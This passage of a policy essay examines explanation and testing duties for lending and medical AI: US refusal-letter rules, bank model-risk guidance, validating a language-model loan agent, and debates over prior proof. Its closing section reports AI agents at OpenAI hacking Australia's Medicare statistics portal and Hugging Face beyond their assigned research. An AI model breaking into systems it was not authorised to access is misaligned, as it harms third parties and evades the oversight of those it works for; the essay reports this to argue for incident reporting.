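|---|---|---|---|---|---|
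| Payment history | 40 | 50 | 10 | 70 | 30 |
| Credit utilisation | 20 | 45 | 25 | 48 | 28 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 20 | 5 | 40 | 25 |
| Inquiries | 10 | 12 | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| Total | 85 | 127 | 42 | 172 | 87 |

Her main problem is utilisation when she is compared with people who barely passed, and payment history when she is compared with all applicants. The answers differ because people who barely passed tend to have poor payment histories too, so payment history does little to separate her from them. Both answers are true, and the CFPB accepts both methods. It also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either one, which is a lenient standard because the two methods can give different results.

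A letter with two reasons would list the same two under either method, but in a different order. If the letter gave only one reason, the method would determine whether she tried to pay down her cards or to make her payments on time. If the lender listed every shortfall above 20 points, she would receive one reason under the first method and three under the second, including her short credit history.

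The main reason for a refusal therefore depends partly on which comparison the lender chooses, even when everyone agrees on the arithmetic. This leaves a lender some room to choose whichever of two true reasons it is more comfortable giving. A letter that gave inquiries as the main reason would still be false, because they counted very little against her on either comparison. The commentary's guidance on choosing a method does not tell lenders to pick one and keep to it. A careful bank would do so anyway, for the same reason that the IDx investigators fixed their performance goals before they saw the data.

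The applicant also can't learn from either ranking how to pass. If she raised her utilisation score to the 45 points typical of people who barely passed, she would have 110 points in total. If she also matched them on payment history, she would have 120 and still fail.

### Models that lenders cannot explain

With a scorecard, the lender knows how many points each factor contributed, but some machine-learning models combine hundreds of inputs in ways that their owners can't readily trace. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders using such models must still give specific and accurate reasons, and may not use a complex algorithm that prevents them from doing so. It also states that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is not a defence.

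The CFPB also said in a note that lenders may use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the decision. One common kind, feature attribution, divides a model's output among its inputs. The agency warned that these explanations only approximate the model, so lenders must be able to check their accuracy, and that this may not be possible for models that are hard to interpret.

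The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed the wording of the letters. Lenders often tick reasons on the sample form, but under the circular they cannot just tick the closest box if it does not describe the real reason. If an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably break the rule, even if the lender believes that the profession predicts income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. The CFPB cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that CompuCredit had reduced customers' credit because they used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

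Neither circular changed the law much. According to CU Times' *CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI for Credit Decisioning* (2022), Elizabeth Sullivan of the credit unions' trade association CUNA found no new interpretation of Regulation B in the 2022 circular and expected it to have little effect on credit unions. The Federal Reserve, which then wrote Regulation B, had already given lenders almost the same instruction against ticking the closest box in 1983, and the court quoted that instruction in Fischl's case.

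On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency said it wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It also saw less need for guidance because it planned to do less enforcement. It complained that much of its past guidance went beyond the law, but it did not identify a fault in either circular.

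Lenders must still give true reasons because the duty comes from an Act of Congress, not from the circulars. The 2023 circular states that such documents impose no legal requirements on outside parties. The agency also left the regulation and its official commentary in place. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which supports lawyers acting for consumers, points out that the government adopted both after formal public comment and cannot easily withdraw them (NCLC, 2025). The NCLC has an interest in this conclusion, but the CFPB's own description of guidance as generally non-binding supports it.

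The regulation has no exception for complicated technology, so the main conclusion of the 2022 circular follows quite directly from the regulation's text. But the regulation also has no test for whether a post-hoc explanation is close enough to the model to count as accurate, so the required accuracy remains uncertain. The circular's position that lenders must validate these explanations is now only an argument that a court may find persuasive.

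The withdrawal probably matters more for enforcement. State authorities, other federal agencies and applicants can still act, and an applicant who wins may recover damages and legal fees. But an applicant who sues would normally have to prove that the stated reasons were false, and the lender holds the evidence. Regulation B requires lenders to give reasons for every refusal, but not to prove that the reasons are true before sending them.

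### What reasons can reveal about discrimination

A single refusal letter seldom exposes discrimination. If the reason given is a short time at the current address, the applicant can't tell whether the lender applies that factor to everyone. A lawyer who collects many letters can notice, for example, that a seemingly neutral factor keeps excluding members of one ethnic group.

A change to Regulation B has made such a discovery less useful. For almost 50 years, the regulation recognised an "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be illegal if it disproportionately harmed a protected group and the lender had no adequate business justification. A rule in force since 21 July 2026 removes the test. The CFPB's page on Regulation B, *12 CFR Part 1002*, states the agency's new view that the Act does not recognise such liability. The rule leaves the section on adverse action notices unchanged,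 as the NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* confirms. Lenders must therefore give the same reasons as before, but under the CFPB's reading a pattern in those reasons supports a claim only if it helps to show intent.

It is still illegal for a lender to deliberately use neutral criteria as proxies, or stand-ins, for a characteristic such as race. Claims based on effects alone are still possible under the Fair Housing Act for home loans, and under some state laws for other kinds of credit. The courts may also overturn the rule. The NCLC describes one lawsuit against it in Washington. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports another, which the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026.

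In a separate rule of May 2026, the CFPB also dropped the reasons for refusals from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans. A small business can still get reasons when it is refused credit, but regulators and others outside the lenders will find it harder to compare reasons across thousands of applications.

Proxies become a bigger problem as lenders use new kinds of data. In November 2026, Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies in lending decisions, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A refusal letter that gives "late rent payments" as a reason can be specific and true without showing whether rent records disadvantage a particular group.

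An applicant's chance of correcting a rent record also depends on where the lender got it. If it came from a consumer reporting company, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name that company, so the applicant knows whom to ask for the file. GMAC had broken this law too. The trial court had found no breach, reasoning that Fischl's credit report contained nothing bad, but the Fifth Circuit held that GMAC still had to disclose the report because it had based its refusal partly on the report's contents.

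### Explanation duties in Europe and Colorado

The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed the same problem under data protection law in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month after an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet. European law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that the firm must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Handing over the mathematical formula would not be enough. If the firm believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

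The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much different data about them would have changed the result. The lender could tell the applicant with 85 points that she would have passed if she had scored 48 points for utilisation, like the average applicant, and 52 instead of 40 for payment history. She would probably find this more useful than either ranking of her shortfalls. But many other combinations would also have brought her to 125, so the lender again has to choose which true explanation to give her.

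Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a further right to people affected by certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. If they ask, the deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's "main elements". This wording is looser than the American requirement to state the factors actually scored. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and the proposed postponement of the Act's high-risk rules may also delay it.

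Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 that covers lending decisions. As first passed, it required deployers to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision, explain the AI system's part in it, and state the type and source of the data. People could also correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where feasible. Legislators have since amended the law, which takes effect in January 2027, and the final duties may be lighter. An appeal to a human would still be an improvement on Regulation B, under which a lender has no further duty after sending a correct letter.

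### Would exact reasons only confuse people?

A lender can object that exact reasons are not necessarily helpful. A lender using a model with 300 inputs may refuse someone because of many small disadvantages, and a complete list would run to several pages. Few applicants would read it, and those who did might worry about a trivial item near the end. The advice about four reasons in the CFPB's own commentary lends the objection some support.

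It does not justify vague reasons. The law requires only the principal reasons, and a specific reason can be as short as a vague one. "Purchases at pawn shops" takes about as much space as "purchasing history". The CFPB also pointed out that lenders don't have to explain why a factor matters. An applicant who gets no such explanation has even more need to know exactly which factor it was.

The objection is stronger when no small group of factors decided the case. If the four largest factors account for only a fifth of the applicant's shortfall, a letter that lists only those four is misleading about the decision as a whole, even if it is accurate about each factor. The lender could group related inputs, so that six measures of card debt become "card balances too high". This seems fair when the applicant would check or change all of them in the same way. Grouping profession and postcode under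 "projected income" would not be fair, because the applicant would not guess that the lender had looked at either. A lender could also send a short letter and offer a longer list to anyone who asks.

For some models, no short list of reasons will be both true and informative. A lender could then use a simpler model for decisions that require reasons. If the complex model predicts repayment better, the lender will then refuse some applicants it would otherwise have accepted. Supporters of true reasons should be willing to accept this openly, but the lender should first have to show that the difference in accuracy is real.

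### True reasons for a bad decision

A lender can comply fully and still make foolish decisions. If it refused everyone whose surname began with N to Z, and said so in every refusal letter, its reasons would be true and specific. Applicants would get some benefit from knowing what to complain about, but the letters would not be evidence that the policy predicts who repays.

The duty also does nothing about wrong approvals. The man who got a loan he can't repay from the loan agent receives no statement of reasons, because the agent approved his application.

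Fischl's case shows how a sensible-sounding reason can leave open whether the lender's rule was sound. GMAC could have told him accurately that he had no record of sustained monthly payments as large as those for the car. He was paying $564.80 a month on his mortgage, but GMAC's system did not count payments on debt secured by real estate. He soon got a $12,000 loan from a local bank at a lower interest rate than GMAC offered. That doesn't prove GMAC wrong, because the bank may simply have been willing to take more risk. To find out whether GMAC was right to ignore mortgage payments, someone would have had to compare the repayment records of many borrowers, which GMAC had access to and Fischl did not.

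## The case for continuous testing and challenge: bank models

GMAC's practice of ignoring mortgage payments rested on an assumption about which borrowers repay. Every model a bank uses contains assumptions like this, some of which are wrong from the start and some of which become wrong later.

Bank supervisors in the United States assume that no model is simply correct, so a bank can't prove once that its model works and then leave it alone. The bank has to understand the model, keep testing it, have capable people challenge it, and limit it to uses that the tests support.

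The best argument for continuous testing is that borrowers change. A model built on loans from years of low unemployment may predict far too few defaults in a recession, even if its code hasn't changed. Diabetic damage to a retina, by contrast, will look much the same in ten years, so the IDx trial should stay informative for a long time. Banks are also well placed to test their models, because they hold the repayment records and lose money when a model predicts too few defaults. They have much less reason to look for errors that harm someone else, such as the refusal of a good borrower.

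### The 2011 guidance and an early failure

The Federal Reserve and the OCC set out this approach in April 2011, after a financial crisis in which banks had relied on models that badly underestimated losses on mortgages. Their guidance is usually called SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's number for it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank regulator, adopted it in 2017. The regulators told banks to check each model's design, compare its predictions with what happened, and review it at least once a year. They also asked for "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with the skill, independence and standing to force changes.

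JPMorgan Chase soon showed how such a review can fail. In January 2012 its model reviewers approved a new way of estimating how much a large portfolio of credit derivatives, run from London, might lose on a bad day. The new model roughly halved the estimate. The bank's investigation later found that employees ran the model through spreadsheets they updated by hand, and that one formula divided by a sum where its author had intended an average. It also found that the reviewers may have overlooked flaws because the business side was pressing them to approve the model quickly. The portfolio lost more than $6 billion that year. The faulty model was only one cause, but it made the traders' positions look safer than they were.

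### One model, step by step

On 17 April 2026 the three regulators replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. For example, a large bank might have a model that estimates the probability that a personal loan will default within a year.

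The bank first decides how much scrutiny the model needs, based on its materiality. Materiality combines the model's purpose with its exposure (how much of the bank's business its output affects). The default model influences $2 billion of lending and helps the bank control its credit risk, so it is clearly material. A model that forecasts how many customers will visit a branch on Fridays is immaterial, and the bank may do little more than keep it on a list and watch whether its use grows. The regulators treat complexity and poor data separately, as part of a model's inherent risk.

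Next, reviewers examine whether the model is conceptually sound. They ask why the developers chose these inputs and these years of data. If the developers used only records of people who had received loans, the reviewers should ask how the model will handle applicants whom the old system would have refused. Reviewers can also check the model's predictions against theory. People with large debts relative to their income should default more often, so if the predicted risk falls as debt rises, something is probably wrong with the data.

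This kind of review works poorly for a model with hundreds of interacting inputs. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators accept that, for some models, it may be more practical to use interpretability measures, which estimate how inputs affect the output, or to compare the model with others. The bank might find mistakes by running a simple model on the same applications and studying the cases where the two models disagree strongly. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two models built on the same flawed records will tend to share the flaw.

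Outcomes analysis compares predictions with events. A year later, the bank sorts 10,000 loans by the default rate that the model predicted for them.

| Predicted default rate | Loans | Defaults predicted | Defaults observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 | 40 | 44 |
| 3% | 3,000 | 90 | 96 |
| 6% | 2,000 | 120 | 171 |
| 12% | 1,000 | 120 | 189 |
| Total | 10,000 | 370 | 500 |

Chance could easily explain the small excess in the two safer groups, but it is a poor explanation for the other two, where about 50% more people defaulted than the model predicted. If defaults were independent, the number in the riskiest group would normally fall within about 20 of the predicted 120, but the actual number was 189. Defaults are not fully independent, because one factory closure can ruin many borrowers at once, but the bank would also need to know about a shared cause like that.

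The model still ranks borrowers correctly, since each group defaulted more often than the one above it in the table. A bank that uses the model only to rank applicants might reasonably keep it as it is. If the bank also uses the predictions to set interest rates, it has been charging its riskiest borrowers too little. It could raise the predictions for those groups by hand (bankers call this an overlay), or recalibrate or rebuild the model.

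Defaults can take a year to appear, so a bank also monitors whether the model still suits its customers, products and market. If the share of self-employed applicants rises from 8% to 20%, the bank should look closely at the model's predictions for them before any have had time to default. Missed payments in the first three months are another early warning.

Somebody then has to act on the findings. Suppose an analyst discovers the excess defaults while the head of lending is trying to meet a sales target. If the analyst reports to the head of lending, or can only file a memo, the finding may change nothing. SR 26-2 keeps the idea of effective challenge, but it also states that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review, not on the structure of the bank's risk management function. That is partly true, but the JPMorgan reviewers presumably knew how to be rigorous, and they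 seem to have needed protection from the people who wanted the model approved.

Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but the regulators allow exceptions, such as for an urgent business need. After a hurricane, a bank might offer emergency loans using a model that its reviewers have only half tested. It should tell the model's users about the known limitations, and it might cap each loan at $5,000 or check the results every week. The bank itself judges whether the need is urgent, whereas a medical device maker can't decide for itself that its product is too urgent to wait for the FDA.

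### Is this a burden of proof?

Under SR 26-2, a bank with poor evidence doesn't automatically lose anything, whereas a party with the burden of proof would. Regulators can still act against unsafe practices, but they have to show that the practice is unsafe. The bank also sets much of the standard of proof, since under the guidance a model is measured against performance thresholds the bank established.

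Developers inside the bank can face something closer to a burden of proof. If reviewers can actually force changes, developers must convince them before the model can run. Supervisors, unlike applicants such as Fischl, can also ask for the validation records without waiting for a complaint. A bank with no records for a model behind $2 billion of loans would have trouble arguing that its practices are sound.

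SR 11-7 was formally guidance too, but banks had more reason to treat it as binding. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that it was a rule, according to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The consequences of poor validation may now be weaker for another reason. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked the regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

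The kind of harm SR 26-2 addresses matters as much as its legal force. SR 11-7 defined model risk as the potential for adverse consequences. The 2026 definition refers to adverse *financial* consequences, and its examples are harms to a bank, such as losses and errors in its accounts. When the default model wrongly refuses a good borrower, the bank loses some interest, and nothing in the table above records the mistake. On the same day, the OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, according to its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026).

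### Why the regulators chose flexibility

The OCC (2026) presented the change as part of reducing unnecessary burden and basing examinations on risk. The regulators expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they need not validate models every year. Less frequent validation is sensible for many models, because a small bank that must validate every minor model annually will spend money on paperwork that it could have spent on its most important model. The size threshold makes less sense for applicants, because a wrong refusal does the same damage whether the bank is large or small.

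Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, also sees a change in the regulators' attitude. On this reading, the 2011 guidance was about the danger of bad models, and in its replacement the regulators also recognise a danger in not using models. They do write that the continued use of models is essential to banks' competitiveness.

Bank regulators left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2 because these technologies are novel and change rapidly. As Stanley reads it, the regulators think definitive guidance is impractical at this speed but still expect banks to deal with the risks. The regulators do tell banks to use their own risk management to work out suitable controls for systems outside the guidance. Device law takes nearly the opposite approach, placing a device whose risks are too poorly understood in the class with the heaviest requirements.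 The bank regulators could have required evidence for each use of generative AI without prescribing the tests, which would have avoided rules that go out of date in a year.

In April 2026 the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". They do not appear to have published it by early December. RegReport's *Agencies’ RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention, underwriting* (2021) describes an earlier request from March 2021, in which five agencies asked banks how they used and controlled AI, including machine learning.

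### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a guide to AI for its examiners as Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Its framework has sixteen components in six groups, or "pillars": purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. For the loan agent, an examiner would ask what the agent may do, what happens if it goes wrong, what prevents improper actions, who watches it and answers for it, and how the bank would recover from a failure. Under the assurance pillar, the examiner would look for evidence that the controls keep working, from testing, records, checks on vendors, internal audit and independent challenge.

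Assurance is the part of the framework closest to a burden of proof, but evidence that a control operates doesn't establish that the decisions are sound. Suppose the bank requires an employee to approve every refusal. Its records could show that someone always does, even if the employee spends ten seconds on each file and never opens the payslips.

The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. The OCC suggests basing the tier on the possible consequences, how much agency the bank has transferred to the system, and the degree of human oversight. Morrison Foerster lists further factors, including whether an action is reversible and whether the bank can explain it. The loan agent would presumably be in a high tier if it sends refusals without anyone's approval. The planned move to larger loans would be a good reason to classify it again, since the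 framework provides for a new assessment after material changes.

None of this obliges the bank to do anything, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks need not use the framework to assess themselves. But a bank that knows what its examiner may ask has a strong reason to prepare an answer. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that regulators were raising AI in routine examinations. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that by October they also wanted to know whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

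Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework on 23 November. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group said the framework does not address the risk that a model will refuse creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group also said the framework omits the principle that a bank's board and senior managers are ultimately responsible for risk, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

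The complaint about inconsistency looks right. The OCC's summary tells examiners that banks don't have to define a separate risk appetite for AI (the amount of risk a bank is willing to accept), but the governance component, as Morrison Foerster describes it, suggests that the board may establish one. That component also weakens the complaint about responsibility, since it gives the board and senior managers a role, though only as something a bank "may" do. On refusals, Better Markets is partly asking for what Regulation B already requires. But there is no duty to check that the reasons given are true, and the framework doesn't add one. In a separate report that month, Better Markets also called for independent audits of lending models. These would address this gap better than another duty to explain, because an auditor could compare a sample of refusal letters with the files behind them.

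Some state officials want to go further than the federal agencies. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state supervisors, who oversee about 79% of US banks, has published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal decision to exclude agentic AI.

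### Where other countries draw the line

The loan agent might be harder to exclude from model risk controls in the United Kingdom. The Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk have applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The regulator counts methods with qualitative output as models, and asks banks to consider similar controls for important rule-based systems, which SR 26-2 excludes. It also expects a named senior manager to be responsible for the whole framework.

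Canada's bank supervisor published a revised guideline, E-23, in September 2025, which takes effect in May 2027. It covers insurers as well as banks and explicitly includes AI and machine learning. Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that cover generative AI and agents, though the final version may differ. Like the American guidance, all of these are supervisory expectations rather than statutes, and they differ from it mainly in what they cover.

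### Trying to validate the loan agent

A cautious American bank could ignore the exclusion and put its loan agent through the same steps as the default model. Stating the agent's purpose and judging its materiality would be fairly easy. Assessing its conceptual soundness would be the first difficult step. Reviewers of the default model can ask whether it makes sense that debt predicts default, but no comparable theory explains how a payslip and a letter about a divorce lead to the next word a language model produces.

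They can still review what the bank built, including the instructions it gives the model and the actions its software allows. They can also compare the agent with a benchmark. For reading documents, the best benchmark is probably the work of experienced loan officers. A second vendor's model would be cheaper, but it may make the same mistakes because its developer may have trained it on much of the same text.

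The usual form of outcomes analysis does not work here because the agent's work has no single outcome. Default is relevant only to the loans the agent approves. For everything else, the bank needs separate checks of whether the income figure matches the payslip, whether a document was really missing, and whether an applicant recorded as withdrawn had actually withdrawn. Some of these checks are easier than back-testing a default model. An employee can compare an income figure with a payslip the same afternoon, and would have caught the self-employed woman's quarterly income by doing so. The bank should keep the results separate. If an agent reads 99% of payslips correctly but wrongly closes a tenth of its files as withdrawn, an average of the two would be of little use.

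The agent is also harder to test because its output can vary for the same file. One run per case is enough for the default model, but the reviewers need to put each test file through the agent several times. If it refuses someone in three runs out of ten, that person's result depends partly on luck. According to Morrison Foerster, this variation is a reason under the OCC's framework to adapt the usual principles.

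Monitoring an agent is harder because it has no fixed list of inputs whose averages the bank can follow. The bank can instead track how often the agent refuses people, asks for the same document again or has its decisions overruled by employees, and investigate any sudden change. Steady figures are only weak reassurance, since an agent that has misread quarterly income from its first day would also have a steady refusal rate.

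Relying on a vendor's model limits all of these checks. The Federal Reserve and the other regulators advise banks to understand a vendor's model, including its design, performance and underlying data. The seller of a credit score can at least show how its predictions turned out for past borrowers, but the vendor of a general-purpose language model has probably never tested it on loan files like this bank's and is unlikely to share its training data. If several lenders build agents on the same model, they may all wrongly refuse an applicant whose documents the model misreads, and no single bank's reviewers would see the pattern.

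The reviewers also have no authority outside the bank. They can make the bank rewrite the agent's instructions, put an employee in charge of refusals or switch the agent off, but they cannot make the vendor correct the model. When the vendor releases a new version, the reviewers may have to repeat tests they have just finished.

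## The case for acting on observed harm

People go without a product while it undergoes trials and reviews. Suppose 1,000 people in a region without eye specialists have diabetic retinopathy and don't know it. A screening program that misses one case in three would still find about 667 of them. If a regulator keeps the program out of clinics for two years while its maker runs a better trial, all 1,000 remain undiagnosed during that time. Those who lose their sight will never learn that the program could have warned them, so they won't complain about the delay.

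Opponents of prior proof therefore want the law to allow new products by default and to intervene when someone shows that they cause harm. The R Street Institute's *Winning the AI Future* calls this "permissionless innovation". The institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, credits the policy with America's success on the internet since the 1990s, and says that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are American. Thierer (2025), a senior fellow at the institute, told a House subcommittee in *Testimony, Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”* that Europe had "decimated its digital technology sector with over-regulation". He warned that American legislators, who had introduced over 1,000 AI bills in less than five months, were about to copy the mistake.

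The company rankings are weak evidence about the cause. The United States also has deeper capital markets than Europe and a huge home market with one main language. Many of the ranked firms sell search, shopping and software, where customers notice bad service and leave.

Federal policy has moved toward Thierer's position. The Trump administration revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*) and in January 2025 issued its own order on "removing barriers" to American leadership in AI. In December 2025 the president told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The CFPB also withdrew its credit circulars. But device makers still need the FDA's permission, and lenders must still give applicants the true reasons for a refusal.

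### Why prior proof may do more harm than good

The cost of a trial hardly depends on how many customers a company has. If a trial costs $5 million, a firm that sells to 2,000 clinics pays $2,500 per clinic, while a firm that sells to 20 pays $250,000 per clinic and may never launch. IDx ran its retinal trial as a start-up, so a small company can manage one, but nobody has a list of the companies that gave up.

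A firm can also learn to satisfy reviewers without becoming good at medicine or lending. The health-care investors who cared more about clearance than about clinical benefit were responding sensibly to the rules. The problem is worse for software, because a vendor may replace its model several times during a two-year trial, so the evidence will be about an outdated version.

The most persuasive complaint is that AI systems are held to a stricter standard than people. No bank runs a trial before it lets a new loan officer refuse applications, and loan officers misread payslips too. If an agent makes half as many mistakes as loan officers do, banning it until it is nearly perfect hurts applicants.

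This is a good reason to set the standard of proof at human performance, but not to drop the burden of proof, because nobody knows whether the agent does better than the officers until someone has checked both. The agent's mistakes also affect more people. An officer who routinely confuses quarterly with annual income harms only that officer's own applicants, while an agent that makes the same mistake harms self-employed applicants at every branch.

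### What regulators can do afterwards

A recall takes a product out of use or corrects it, which for software may only require an update. The manufacturer usually starts the recall, though the FDA can order one. Incident reporting requires companies to tell an authority about failures, ideally including those that did little damage, so that others can avoid them. Liability makes whoever caused the harm pay for it, and that prospect should make companies careful even without official approval of their products.

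In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid's system, in use from 2012 to 2020, had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves. Among other things, the agency accused the company of failing to test the system's accuracy before using it, but the settlement came 11 years after the company had started flagging people.

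### What happened after 1962

The best-known attempt to measure the cost of requiring proof in advance is the economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required drug makers to show that their drugs were effective. Peltzman counted an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs with an ingredient not sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He used the earlier relationship between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs to estimate how many would have appeared without the amendments. He then valued the missing drugs by estimating what buyers would have been willing to pay for them.

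The amendments should also have kept people from wasting money on useless drugs. Peltzman reasoned that if many drugs introduced before 1962 were useless, doctors would have found out and stopped prescribing them, so sales of those drugs should have dropped more sharply after the first few years than sales of later drugs. He found little sign of this. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), an admiring profile in a libertarian magazine, reports that the cost of developing a drug doubled and that the net loss was $300–400 million a year. Reason describes the loss as preventable sickness and death, but the figure estimates lost value to buyers in dollars.

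*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (McGuire, Nelson and Spavins, 1975) is a critical comment published in the same journal. An earlier *Reason* article predicted that the FDA's defenders would object to treating consumers as judges of whether a drug works, and that objection is right. A patient who recovers after taking a useless pill will probably credit the pill, and so may the doctor. Sales of a useless drug can therefore stay high for the same reason that the loan agent's complaints log stays empty.

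There is direct evidence that a drug's sales were a poor guide to whether it worked. The 1962 law also required the FDA to review the drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938, and panels of outside experts helped. By 1984 the agency had classed over 1,000 of some 3,400 products as ineffective. Many of these probably just lacked good trials and hadn't been shown to be useless, but the number is hard to reconcile with the idea that the market had already weeded out the bad drugs.

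The drop in new drugs is harder to dismiss, although other changes may have contributed. Chemists may, for example, have already made the easy discoveries. Economists compared the United States with Britain, which had the same science but looser rules. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell in both countries, but it fell further in the United States. This suggests that regulation caused a good part of the decline and something else caused the rest. The 1962 law also can't be responsible for all of the rise in development costs. One history of drug approval from the Cato Institute puts the cost of developing a drug in 1976 at 10 to 20 times its level in the early 1960s.

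*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a page arguing that the FDA kills more people than it saves, adds two comparisons. One is between the United States and countries with other rules. The other uses off-label prescribing, in which doctors give a drug for a purpose other than the one the FDA approved it for. Off-label use is an interesting test because it is common and no regulator has checked that the drug works for the new purpose. But every such drug has passed the FDA's safety review for its approved purpose, so off-label use can't show what a market without any review would look like.

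*Peltzman Revisited* updates the argument with two cases. After 2017, lower barriers for generic drugs brought more manufacturers into the market and reduced prices. The accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". The vaccine case is strong evidence that delay can do great harm, but much weaker evidence against requiring proof, because the first vaccines went through randomised trials with tens of thousands of people before the FDA authorised them. Governments saved time by paying for factories before the results were in, and the FDA reviewed the data quickly.

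### Reading the recall figures

Recall counts alone are a poor way to compare products that met a high standard of proof with those that met a low one. In 2011 Diana Zuckerman and two colleagues examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA had placed in its most serious category. The FDA had cleared 80 of these devices as substantially equivalent to older ones and had given 21 full premarket approval, the stricter route. But cleared devices vastly outnumber approved ones, so they would account for most recalls even if they were safer.

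Dubin and colleagues (2021) calculated recalls as a share of devices and got the opposite result. About 11% of the roughly 28,000 devices cleared between 2008 and 2017 were later recalled, compared with 27% of some 300 approved ones. The FDA reserves full approval for products such as heart valves and implanted defibrillators, which are dangerous when they fail and which doctors watch closely, so the higher recall rate doesn't show that approval makes devices worse.

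Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues reported in 2025 that 60 of 950 AI medical devices authorised by the FDA had been involved in 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without reported clinical validation were the most affected. The timing suggests that better testing would have caught some of these faults. But the FDA's list of AI devices includes scanners with AI functions, so a recall may have nothing to do with the AI. The other 890 devices may also have faults. A program that misses one tumour in ten may never be recalled, because each missed tumour looks like bad luck.

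None of these studies compares similar devices that met different standards of proof, and all of them count only the faults that somebody found.

### Harm that nobody sees or reports

A regulator can act on harm only if someone notices it, traces it to a product and reports it. On 19 June 2026 an AI agent at OpenAI hacked the Australian government's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and the government did not hear of it for almost three months. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails released in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal system without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get into another agency's data, then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

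OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review that covered "billions" of test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed an inbox for public tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal. Staff first saw the message about 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor. The delay is more worrying. For 83 days the agency that owned the portal could not have acted on the harm because it didn't know there was any. OpenAI knew for the last 29 of those days. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic later told parliament that it was up to them whether to report such a breach, but that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia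 to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

Developers may also be the last to learn that their systems are causing harm. Another OpenAI agent spent days hacking the tech firm Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat was over and someone had alerted the FBI, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

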